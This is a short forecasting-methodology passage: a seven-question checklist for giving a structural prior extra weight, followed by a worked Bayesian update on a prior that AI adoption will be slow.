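A forecaster who wants to give a structural prior more than 25% should be able to answer yes to these questions:

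1. **Does the evidence for the mechanism come from outside the disputed trend?** The heat limit on processor speeds passes this test, but "growth always slows" doesn't.
2. **Does the prior give a date, a size or a direction?** Friedman and Phelps predicted that inflation would keep rising. A prior that is compatible with every result can't earn extra weight from any of them.
3. **Is it about the quantity in the forecast?** Slow adoption applies to employment, but not to hacking by criminals.
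4. **Did the forecaster write it down before seeing the conflicting data?** If not, it should start at the default weight, however convincing it now sounds.
5. **Does every explanation for a miss lead to a new prediction?** Someone who dismisses a high score because the benchmark is unrepresentative should predict poor results on real work, and say where those results will appear. If that prediction fails too, the prior should lose the weight it would have lost the first time.
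6. **Would the forecaster have raised the same objection to data they liked?** A confidence interval that is too wide to show fast growth is also too wide to show a slowdown.
7. **Has the forecaster committed to the evidence that would lower the weight, and by how much?**

The last answer should contain numbers. Someone who gives slow adoption a 75% weight in December 2026 could ask whether the share of work hours spent using AI, which was 5.3% in August, will reach 12% by August 2027. Suppose they give this a 10% chance if slow adoption is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. If the share reaches 12%, the odds of slow adoption being right fall from 3 to 0.6 and its weight drops to 38%. If it doesn't, the weight rises to 84%. They should write down both numbers now and give a copy to someone who disagrees with them.
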